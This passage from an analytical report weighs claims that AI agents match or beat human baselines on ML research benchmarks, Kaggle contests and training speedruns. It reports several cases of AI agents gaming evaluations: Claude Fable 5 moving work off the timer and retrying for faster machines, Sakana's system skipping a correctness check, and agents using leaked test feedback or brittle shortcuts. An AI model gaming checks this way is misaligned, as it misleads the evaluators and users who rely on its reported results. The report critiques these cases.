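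The human score is the best of three attempts at each paper, whereas o1's is the average of three runs. This favours the humans, because the best of three equally skilled attempts is expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the average.

Part of the comparison can be redone, because Starace and colleagues published the score of every 12-hour o1 run:

| Paper | o1's average | o1's best of three |
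|---|---|---|
| All-in-One Simulation-Based Inference | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| Functional Reward Encodings | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| All three | 20.0% | 25.6% |

Taking the best 12-hour run instead of the average adds 5.6 points to o1's score. The published 26.6% evidently comes from the 36-hour runs, since the 12-hour average on these papers is 20.0%. There are no individual scores for the 36-hour runs, but if picking the best of them added about as much, o1 would have reached roughly 32%, still about nine points behind the PhDs.

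The other correction, replacing the best human score with the average, is impossible because the individual human scores are also unpublished. For the average PhD to be no better than o1, the standard deviation between people working on the same paper would have to be about 17 points (the 14.8-point gap ÷ 0.85). The true threshold is probably higher, since the evaluators picked the leaders after one week, and the leader at that stage would not always have finished first. A spread of more than 17 points is conceivable with averages this low, but it would be large. The typical participant therefore probably beat o1 too, but by much less than the headline gap.

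The evaluators also used a rubric to pick the best attempts. An employer who hired three PhDs to replicate a paper wouldn't have that rubric, so the best-of-three score is somewhat higher than the employer could expect.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that "models do not yet outperform the human baseline". Specifically, on three ML papers, the PhDs whose attempts led after a week scored 41.4% after 48 logged hours, while o1 averaged 26.6% over three runs of up to 36 hours. The PhDs worked on papers they felt confident about and could use AI assistants. Their pay is unknown. The claim *stands in a narrower form*, because o1 was ahead in the early hours and the baseline is the best of three PhDs rather than a typical PhD.

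### DeepCode's claim to have passed the PhDs

DeepCode is a scaffold from the University of Hong Kong. It condenses a paper into a plan, writes the code one file at a time, keeping short summaries of finished files, and then tests and repairs it. Li, Li and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in *DeepCode* (2025) "surpassing PhD-level human experts from top institutes on key reproduction metrics".

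The comparison uses the same three papers as OpenAI's 48-hour result. The human figure is 72.4%, which is the PhDs' best-of-three score on Code Development requirements alone. DeepCode's figure is an average of three runs per paper on Code-Dev. The text puts it at 75.9% and a table in the appendix at 76.7%. The list of individual runs explains the discrepancy, since the printed averages for two of the papers are slightly lower than the runs beside them imply. Recalculating from the runs gives 76.7%:

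| Paper | DeepCode's runs | Average | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-One Simulation-Based Inference | 76.9%, 74.7%, 75.9% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Functional Reward Encodings | 84.4%, 82.3%, 80.3% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance | 73.4%, 80.0%, 62.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| All three | | 76.7% | 80.4% |

Li and colleagues compared DeepCode's average score with the best human attempts, which put DeepCode at a disadvantage. When the best of three attempts is used for both, DeepCode's lead grows from 4.3 points to 8. Its runs on these papers cost about $9 each, assuming the cost column is in dollars, which is far less than a PhD would be paid for 48 hours of work.

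The PhDs attempted the full task, so they had to divide their 48 hours between writing code, running it and trying to match the results, whereas DeepCode was graded only on its code. This weakens the comparison, but how much is uncertain. o1 scored 43.3% on the Code Development requirements of the full test and 43.4% on Code-Dev, so having to run experiments apparently did not lower its coding score. But o1 got hardly any experiments to work, and people who spend days debugging a training run have less time left for the remaining code.

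A high score for code also says little about whether a replication works. When Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full test, the correlation was 0.48. Squaring that gives 0.23, so the code score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the full score. Their fitted line is:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The line predicts that DeepCode's 76.7% would correspond to a full score of about 40%, roughly level with the PhDs' 41.4%. The prediction is very rough because the line describes a different model and the correlation is weak, but it gives no reason to think that DeepCode would have beaten the PhDs on the full test.

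The judge is another reason to doubt DeepCode's lead. Li and colleagues used o3-mini, as OpenAI had, so both sides had the same judge. But its F1 score on code requirements is only 0.72, and a small systematic preference for DeepCode's style could produce a lead of 4 points, or even 8.

DeepCode's lead over other agents is more convincing. On a set of five papers, it scored 85% on Code-Dev, while Anthropic's Claude Code scored 59% with the same underlying model. DeepCode's figures in that comparison match its first run on each paper, but averaging all three runs still gives 82%.

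The claim *stands in a narrower form*. On three papers, DeepCode with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 76.7% for code that an AI judge read but nobody ran. The best of three PhD attempts at those papers had scored 72.4% on the same kind of requirement, as part of a larger task. Li and colleagues also conclude that DeepCode surpassed the PhDs in "reproduction accuracy". That conclusion is *not supported by its baseline*, because the AI judge never checked whether DeepCode had reproduced a result.

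### Contamination

The authors' code is online for almost every paper in PaperBench. The benchmark bans opening that code, but the ban doesn't prevent a model from recalling code it learned in training. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned it, since the papers dated from 2024, but warned that later models might.

The authors' repositories are often incomplete, and they don't include the single script that PaperBench requires. Remembering them should therefore help an agent more with writing the code than with getting the whole set of experiments to run. If so, memory could inflate scores more on Code-Dev than on the full PaperBench.

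DeepCode can look up related code online. Li and colleagues found that this improved the scores of a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by as much as 70%, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that the larger model had already learned the usual ways of implementing such methods. The experiment can't show whether this was only general skill, which the benchmark is meant to measure, or also included memorized details of these particular papers.

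OpenAI held out a set of papers for its own use. Comparing a new model's scores on the public and private papers would be a direct test if the two sets were about equally difficult and equally hard to find online.

### Full-benchmark scores in 2026

In April 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, introduced AiScientist, a team of agents that share their plans, logs and results through files. They ran the full test on all 20 papers, giving each agent 24 hours per paper. They also tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. Their scores for each paper make it possible to work out an average for the three that the PhDs attempted:

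| | All 20 papers | The PhDs' three papers |
|---|---|---|
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7% | 31.1% |
| AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 33.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| o1, 36 hours (2025) | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| PhDs, best of three, 48 hours (2025) | Not tested | 41.4% |

None of the 2026 agents reached the human score. Chen and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model, and even the best score from any combination on each paper averages only 40.2%.

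These numbers are less comparable than they look. The agents had 24 hours, half as long as the PhDs, and it took the PhDs about 24 hours to overtake o1. The agents also had a different graphics chip, Nvidia's H20. The most important difference is that the judge was GPT-5.4 instead of o3-mini. GPT-5.5 scored only about three points higher than o1 had a year earlier, a surprisingly small gain for a much stronger model. A stricter judge and the shorter time limit might each explain some of that. Grading all 20 papers cost Chen and colleagues about $832, or $42 a paper, so OpenAI could have GPT-5.4 regrade the PhDs' three final submissions for around $125. That would remove one of the largest uncertainties in the comparison.

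Chen and colleagues don't claim to have beaten the PhDs, but they introduce the subject by contrasting 21% for the best reported agent with 41% for the PhDs, which makes the PhDs look twice as good. The 21% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over 20 papers, while the 41% is the best of three human attempts on three papers. In 2025, o1 scored 26.6% on those three papers, or perhaps 32% if its best of three attempts is also used. A twofold human lead is *not supported by its baseline*, although the PhDs were probably ahead.

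*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested whether three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, can work for as long as someone asks. The tasks include three PaperBench papers, with requested times ranging from five minutes to 3.3 hours. Even the longest is a small fraction of the PhDs' 48 hours, so these runs can't show how the models and the PhDs would compare with equal time. Given 48 hours per paper, the newer models may well beat the PhDs.

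Many other recent PaperBench scores can't be compared with the human baseline because the name now covers several different tests. OpenAI lists a ten-paper version in the GPT-5.2-Codex system card, which describes the model's safety tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses Code-Dev with GPT-4o-mini as the judge to save money. In OpenAI's original check, that judge had an F1 score of 0.59 on code requirements, compared with 0.45 for random guessing.

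The claim that agents still trail PhDs at replicating papers *stands in a narrower form*. The narrower claim is that the seven combinations of agent and model that Chen and colleagues tested in spring 2026 averaged between 17% and 34% on three papers after 24 hours, as graded by GPT-5.4, while the best of three PhD attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, as graded by o3-mini. For the strongest models of late 2026, the claim is *not supported by its baseline* until someone tests them on the PhDs' three papers with the same 48 hours and the same judge.

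## Kaggle competitors as the baseline

Kaggle is a website that hosts ML problems as public contests. Each contest produces a ranking of up to several thousand teams, so an evaluator who reuses the problem gets a human baseline without hiring anyone. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) reuses 75 of these contests. The best agent of October 2024 scored well enough for a medal in 17% of its attempts, and by mid-February 2026 the best agents with no reported use of leaked test answers had reached 61%. However, the people whose scores set the medal thresholds often used older methods, and most of them were scored on different test data. Live contests avoid both problems, and in eight of them an agent called CoMind ranked above 92.6% of competitors on average. The best-known claim based on Kaggle contests, that an agent had reached the site's Grandmaster level, fails when compared with how people earn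 that title.

### Contests, leaderboards and medals

Competitors receive training data with the correct answers and test data without them. They train a model, run it on the test data and upload its predictions. During the contest, Kaggle scores each upload on one part of the test data and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The other part determines the private leaderboard, which gives the final ranking.

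Kaggle needs a private leaderboard as well as a public one because teams can often make up to five submissions a day. Over two months, that gives them up to 300 chances to keep a change that raised their public score by luck. In *MLE-bench*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they compare agents with the private one.

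Medals depend on a team's final rank and the size of the field:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which takes its gold thresholds from the same leaderboards, states that gold goes to the top 10 + 0.002 × N teams in a contest with N teams. With 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold, the rest of the top 100 get silver, and the rest of the top 200 get bronze. The team in 201st place gets no medal, although it beat 90% of the others. With 90 teams, a team in 36th place gets bronze after beating only 61% of the others.

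### How MLE-bench reuses old contests

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed contests. They removed those that Kaggle users had organised, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They rated 22 of these as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting model training. These form Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

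An agent has 24 hours per contest and a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics chip. It can check that its submission file is valid but isn't supposed to see a score, which is a disadvantage compared with the human competitors, who could see their scores on the public leaderboard. The main result is the share of attempts that would have earned any medal.

For most contests, agents are scored on different test data from the people Kaggle ranked. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set. They then look up where the agent's score would have fallen on the original leaderboard. They checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with that leaderboard, and expect scores to be comparable "especially on average".

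The comparison with human competitors can still be very inaccurate for individual contests. In a contest about finding structures in kidney images, the new test set has three images. In a speech-recognition contest, the new test set can include speakers who also appear in the training data, which makes the task easier. But when part of the original training data becomes the test set, agents have less data to train on than the competitors had.

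### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold that searches over programs and had also helped it on RE-Bench. It reached medal level in 16.9% of attempts, averaged over 16 runs per contest, and beat the median team in 29.4%. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7% with AIDE but 0.8% and 4.4% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

Chan and colleagues also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts earns a medal. If c of an agent's n runs at a contest earned one, then

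pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 4 medals in 16 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%. Over all 75 contests, o1-preview's pass@8 was 34.1%. Had it had the same 16.9% chance in every contest, eight attempts would have brought that to 77%. It therefore won medals repeatedly in some contests and almost never in most of the others. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt earned the medal, which takes the hidden test score.

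The leaderboard on the code page of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* had these entries at the top in mid-February 2026, shown here with the best agent from 2024:

| Agent | Models | Hours per contest | Medals, all 75 | Medals, Lite | Developers reported using leaked test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 24 | 77.8% | 90.9% | Yes |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 62.7% | 77.3% | Yes |
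| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% | 80.3% | No |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% | 80.3% | No |
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% | 35.9% | Not recorded |

OpenAI asks developers to average at least three runs per contest, so these are not best-of-k scores in the usual sense. But the agent searches extensively within each run. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent design, where the agent drafts many solutions, improves the promising ones, and records what it learned from each change. This searching is legitimate as long as the agent picks its final submission using only training data it held back.

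Agents are tested on different hardware. OpenAI recommends an A10 GPU but doesn't require one, and MLEvolve ran on a far more powerful H200. In 2024 hardware made little difference to GPT-4o, which did about as well without a GPU (9.1%) as with one (8.7%). It may matter more now for agents that make better use of it. *Praxist* (2026) tests another agent on all 75 contests but doesn't place its results beside the leaderboard's, because the entries there follow different conventions for runs.

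### Leaks in the benchmark

OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 contests. In four of them, the files given to agents reveal the test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one, agents must predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and the data includes a field that reveals the outcome. These four contests can't explain the rise since 2024. MLEvolve's 61.3% means it won 46 medals on average. Even if four of those came from leaks, it would still have 42 medals in the other 71 contests, or 59%.

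Feedback from the test set is potentially more serious. The developers of Orze, a rival agent, wrote that Disarray had been disqualified for using it. Human competitors got feedback from the public leaderboard, but their final rank depended on separate data that gave them no feedback. An agent that gets feedback from the final test set is not checked against separate data in this way. The leakage column in OpenAI's table relies on developers' reports, so a "No" means only that nobody reported leakage.

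Lite scores deserve more caution than scores on all 75 contests. Orze's own 90.9% is 20 medals out of 22, and OpenAI lists faults in five of those 22 contests. In three of the five, the top score is barely better than the median, so a tiny improvement can move a submission past hundreds of teams. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71% from one run on each of seven contests chosen from Lite. That is six medals, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

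### What "medal level" means

A Kaggle field includes both beginners who upload one file and professionals who compete for years, so the median is a weak standard. But winning a medal in a big contest means beating nearly all the serious entrants. Competitors often had weeks or months, could work in teams, and chose contests that suited them. The 75 contests offered average prizes of about $26,000. In effort and incentives, Kaggle competitors are a far stronger baseline than a contractor working for an afternoon.

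This baseline's weakness is its age, because an agent can download a pretrained model that didn't exist when the contest closed. Agent K's developers, who made the Grandmaster claim, counted 29 medals in their own set of old contests, but only 19 after excluding submissions that relied on models released after the deadline. If MLEvolve lost the same share, its 61% would fall to about 40%. This is only a rough guide because the agents and contests differ, but it suggests that access to later models matters more than the known leaks do.

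Contamination is harder to measure. Winners often publish their solutions, and most of MLE-bench's test answers come from the contests' public training data, so a model may have seen both. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between GPT-4o's familiarity with a contest and its score. This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but much stronger models may recall more.

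The 2024 and 2026 claims both *stand in a narrower form*. The 2024 claim was that o1-preview reached at least bronze level in 16.9% of contests. The narrower claim is that single 24-hour runs, mostly scored on new test data and free to use newer methods, would have placed that high on the original leaderboards. For 2026, it is that MLEvolve, with 12 hours and an H200, would have done so in 61.3% of contests. Neither result shows how the agents would have ranked against the same competitors equipped with today's tools. The 2026 scores also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

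### Why an agent can beat 89% of the field and win nothing

Some developers report a beat ratio, the share of leaderboard entrants that a submission outscores. Unlike a medal count, it distinguishes a submission that narrowly missed a medal from one that finished near the bottom. But outscoring an abandoned entry raises the ratio as much as outscoring a professional team.

DrivenData, which runs its own data-science contests, tested two agents on three of its past ones. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, reports that each agent had 24 hours, one mid-range consumer graphics chip and no expert guidance. DrivenData doesn't use Kaggle's medals, but the ranks are easy to convert:

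| Contest | Agent | Final rank | Beat ratio | Kaggle equivalent | Equivalent for its best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 of 573 | 91% | Bronze | Silver |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 20 of 573 | 97% | Silver | Gold |
| Who got a flu vaccine | Claude Opus 4.5 | 251 of 2,277 | 89% | None | None |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 297 of 2,277 | 87% | None | None |
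| Children's literacy recordings | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 37 | 11% | None | None |
| | GPT-5.2-Codex | 19 of 37 | 49% | None | Bronze |

On the vaccine data, Claude outscored 89% of competitors but finished 24 places below the bronze cut-off, which was 227th. Yet its score closed 93% of the gap between DrivenData's example solution and the winning score. The leading scores were so close together that the remaining 7% spanned 250 places.

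The last column shows each result after replacing the agent's final submission with its best one, chosen afterwards using the hidden score. This raises the result by one medal class in three of the six cases. An agent's final submission was often worse than an earlier one it had rejected, because the agent had overfitted to its training data.

Clark concludes that agents level off before the top of the leaderboard. This *stands in a narrower form*, as a finding about two agents given a day and one modest chip. Codex's best rank on the literacy recordings rose from 12th to 7th when DrivenData got it to run for nine days, so the limit isn't fixed. Both agents did worst in that contest, which was also the only one of the three with prize money.

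### Agent K and the Grandmaster title

In November 2024, a team mostly from Huawei introduced Agent K, which takes the web address of a Kaggle contest and does everything from cleaning the data to submitting predictions. *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) credited the agent with six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals, and called this equivalent to a Grandmaster's record under Kaggle's system.

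People become Kaggle competition Grandmasters by winning five gold medals, at least one of them without teammates. Dieter (2022), a Grandmaster, calls the solo gold the last and most difficult requirement, because most competitors work in small teams. According to Wang's *How This NVIDIA Kaggle Grandmaster Merges Innovation and Play*, Kazuki Onodera needed four years and five golds to earn the title, which about 300 of Kaggle's 19 million users held.

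Agent K's developers submitted its entries to contests and worked out which medal each score would have earned, but it did not win those medals. According to a footnote, they included community contests and playground contests, which are Kaggle's practice series. Kaggle doesn't normally give medals for either, and the strongest competitors have less reason to try hard in them. By a similarly loose count, o1-preview also qualified as a Kaggle Grandmaster, since it averaged seven golds on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues pointed this out a month before the Agent K paper appeared, but added that some of their contests gave no medals, that their data and grading differed from Kaggle's, and that agents often had newer technology than the human competitors.

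The paper's skill ratings also undercut its title. Grosnit and colleagues used Elo-MMR, which estimates skill from who beats whom across several contests. Agent K ranked in the top 38% of 5,856 competitors, which they describe as comparable to Expert, two levels below Grandmaster. Its rating also fell between the first and third quartiles of the Grandmasters' ratings. So at least a quarter of the Grandmasters in the pool were rated no higher than someone who beats 62% of the field, which means they performed worse in these contests than in the ones that earned them the rank.

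Grosnit and colleagues later expanded the work and retitled it *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*. This version covers 81 contests and separates those that awarded real medals from the rest. Agent K would have won four golds and four silvers in the medal contests, one gold short of the Grandmaster requirement even with hindsight and newer models. Its rating was in the top 18% of 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. That is slightly above the median for Masters, the level below Grandmaster.

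The Grandmaster claim is *not supported by its baseline*. The new version drops it from the title, which is close to a withdrawal, but substitutes a lower claim without presenting the change as a correction. The lower claim *stands in a narrower form*. Agent K's rating was about that of a typical Master on a mixture of old medal contests and practice contests, and in some of them it used models that were unavailable to the original competitors. The best evidence that this result isn't all due to memory is that Agent K outscored more than 88% of participants in two practice contests that ended after its main language model's training cut-off.

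### Live contests

Most of these problems go away when an agent enters a contest that is still running. Nobody has published the winning solution, everyone has access to the same generation of tools, and Kaggle scores all entrants on the same data.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, entered their agent in eight such contests. CoMind used OpenAI's o4-mini, one Nvidia A6000 chip and up to 24 hours per contest, with four copies of its coding agent working in parallel. These are the ranks they report, with the medal that Kaggle's rule would give for each:

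| Contest | Rank | Medal equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 of 1,966 | Gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 of 51 | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 of 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 of 788 | Silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 of 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 of 67 | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 of 167 | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 of 827 | Bronze |

All eight of CoMind's live ranks are at medal level, whereas its medal rate on MLE-bench's old contests was 36%. Live contests are unlikely to be that much easier for an agent with no hindsight. One likely reason for the gap is that the ranks are public leaderboard positions in unfinished contests, so teams that joined later or saved their best work for the end could have pushed CoMind down. MABe Behavior's 51 teams may be an early count. The choice of contests also matters, since at least one belongs to the practice series.

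CoMind also had help from its opponents, because it starts by collecting the best public code and the most popular discussions for a contest, then tries to improve on them. The rules allow this, and human competitors do it too. But anyone could have gained part of CoMind's lead over the field by copying the best public solution, and the beat ratio doesn't separate that part from CoMind's own contribution.

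Li and colleagues claim that CoMind outperformed 92.6% of human competitors on average. The claim *stands in a narrower form*. With a day of computing per contest and access to other entrants' public code, CoMind ranked above an average of 92.6% of the teams then on the leaderboards of eight unfinished contests. Some of those teams were presumably using AI as well, so calling them "human competitors" is also too simple. Final private ranks would settle most of the uncertainty. CoMind used o4-mini, which dates from April 2025, and the same scaffold would probably rank higher with a late-2026 model.

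The highest finish went to a person working with agents. NVIDIA says one of its data scientists came first in Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest, which asked competitors to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The winning entry combined 150 models, selected from 850. Language-model agents did much of the experimenting, and the data scientist directed them to follow a method developed by Kaggle Grandmasters. The claim that agents helped an expert win *stands as stated*, but the broader claim that agents alone can beat every Kaggle competitor is *not supported by its baseline*, because an expert directed the agents.

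## Published records and methods as the baseline

Some comparisons have no human participants and instead test whether an agent can improve on the best published result, such as a record time or the method in a well-received paper. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 7.6%, after evaluators removed the gains that came from breaking the rules. In another test, GPT-5 beat a paper's method in one run of 15, and only on one of two metrics. Published records can be demanding baselines because they are the best of everyone's attempts. But people rarely report how many hours went into them, so when an agent beats one, it is usually unclear whether it has surpassed years of human work or a few weekends of it.

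### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

A speedrun is a contest to train a model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and contestants train a model to label 94% of the test pictures correctly. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) came from a team that entered an early contest when the leader's training time was a little over an hour. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, used one Nvidia A100 chip and later cut the time to 2.59 seconds. By 2026 the company Hiverge held the record at 1.98 seconds.

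In July 2026, evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's program. Fable 5 improved on it by training first on pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then at 28 × 28, and finally at the full 32 × 32, so that the early steps need much less compute. It found some form of this technique in four of its five runs. The technique was already common in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger picture collection, but nobody had published it for the CIFAR-10 contest.

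Fable 5 also gained time in ways that had nothing to do with faster training. It moved data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted programs in the hope of landing on a faster machine, and let the chip cool for 60 seconds before each timed run. The evaluators reran its best program 200 times under stricter timing. How much of the gain counts depends on what the clock includes:

| How the best program is timed | Time | Gain over Hiverge's 1.978 seconds |
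|---|---|---|
| All preparation counted, averaged over many machines | 1.828 seconds | 7.6% |
| Data preparation left off the clock | 1.766 seconds | 10.7% |
| Slower machines excluded as well | 1.726 seconds | 12.7% |

The timing program that scored the agents as they worked was more generous still, and credited Fable 5 with 22.0%.

The evaluators moved the other two models back to Jordan's older program, where the measured gains were 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT 5.5. Most of that came when the agents shortened the training schedule, reversing a change the evaluators had made so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%. These gains are therefore little evidence that either model improved on Jordan's work.

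The evaluators called 1.98 seconds the human record, which is doubtful. Hiverge sells an AI system that discovers algorithms, and insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025) reports that the system had found training algorithms better than human-engineered ones. If the 1.98-second CIFAR-10 program was one of them, Fable 5 beat an earlier AI, and the last human record was Jordan's 2.59 seconds. It is also unclear how hard people had tried to lower the record. Jordan wrote the 2024 paper alone, and the evaluators picked this contest partly because people had not pushed the record especially hard.

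The claim that Fable 5 set a new record *stands in a narrower form*. The best of its five runs started from the record program and cut the time from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds, measured after the evaluators removed the rule-breaking. The claim that it beat a human record is *not supported by its baseline*.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make code for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, the standard library for such work. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders failed to verify the speed-ups, and the company then admitted that the system had found a way to skip the correctness check in some cases. This report therefore counts the claim as *withdrawn*.

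### How much work went into the NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun asks contestants to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a target prediction error on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. These records aren't purely human either, since four of the 77 credit an AI agent alongside a person, including one from Hiverge. Another of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

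This record is unusual in having an estimate of the effort behind it. In the July 2026 study that tested agents on the speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records and had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record. It then multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to bring them into line with what the contributors remembered. The total came to about 1,650 hours, less than one person's full-time working year. For recent records, a 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

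These figures probably understate the effort. The total excludes about 500 further hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and discussion, as well as the work of other researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

METR gave each of six models up to five days and $10,000 for tokens and computer time. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the training time by about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would cut it by about 4%. The contest's maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too brittle to accept, such as one that kept training past the end of the schedule and stopped as soon as the error first reached the target. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's were usable.

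Whether people or Opus 4.8 come out ahead depends largely on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $2,500, they overtake Opus 4.8 once each side has spent about $3,300. If it costs them $10,000, they overtake it at $14,400, which is more than METR let the agent spend.

METR concluded that autonomous agents had so far had minimal effect on progress in this contest. That conclusion holds only for single runs of models up to mid-2026 with a scaffold METR considers inefficient, and it assumes that METR's estimate of human cost is about right.

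Agents can find much larger improvements in code that fewer people have already tried to improve. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days on the training code of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a larger model, a useful check that they worked elsewhere, and together they gave an 11% speed-up. An 11% gain over one person's starting code is not directly comparable to a 1.5% gain over a heavily contested record, and the smaller gain may have been harder to get.

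### Prime Intellect's runs with and without the internet

Another track of the NanoGPT speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's weights) and a few related settings. In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect announced in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* that two agents had beaten the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry.

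Both agents could read other people's entries, and their best programs combined methods from those entries. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments, which took around 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent made any improvement.

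The May claim *holds in a narrower form*. With that much computing power, regular supervision and access to people's latest entries, the better agent found a combination of mostly existing methods that needed 2% fewer steps than the human record at the time.

For the follow-up in August, the company cut off internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, all starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600, although the contest had not yet accepted that entry. The best results were:

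| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726, after 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920, after 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930, after 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018, after 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042, after 6.1 days | 36% |

Most models had at least three runs, and the company continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that stage, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps. If the results follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and picking the best of three runs gains about 41 steps. This selection affects the order of the middle rows but explains little of Fable 5's 564-step improvement.

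Prime Intellect held its agents to a stricter test than the contest used, which puts them at a disadvantage against the human record. The contest had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but the program needed 3,290 to pass the company's test. If the human record also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 closed 87% of the gap.

Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled ones already in the literature. The better models mainly ran better experiments. They retested borderline ideas, retried failed ones after the program had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping.

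Human records also rely heavily on existing ideas. METR classified entries in the timed contest by the source of their main idea, and judged that only a third of entries since January 2025 used an idea that originated in the speedrun. Over the whole contest, ideas imported directly from papers and libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and invented ideas 1.6-fold. A third is still more than none, but "fundamentally new" is a stricter standard than METR's. Nobody has judged agents and humans by the same standard, so a claim that agents are less inventive than human speedrunners is *not supported by its baseline*.

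The claim that Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap *stands in a narrower form*. Its most promising run did so in nearly nine days on eight H200 chips, measured against an unconfirmed record. Nobody has estimated how many hours went into that record, and people may have built it partly on the programs Prime Intellect's agents made public in May.

### ResearchGym: the best run and the typical run

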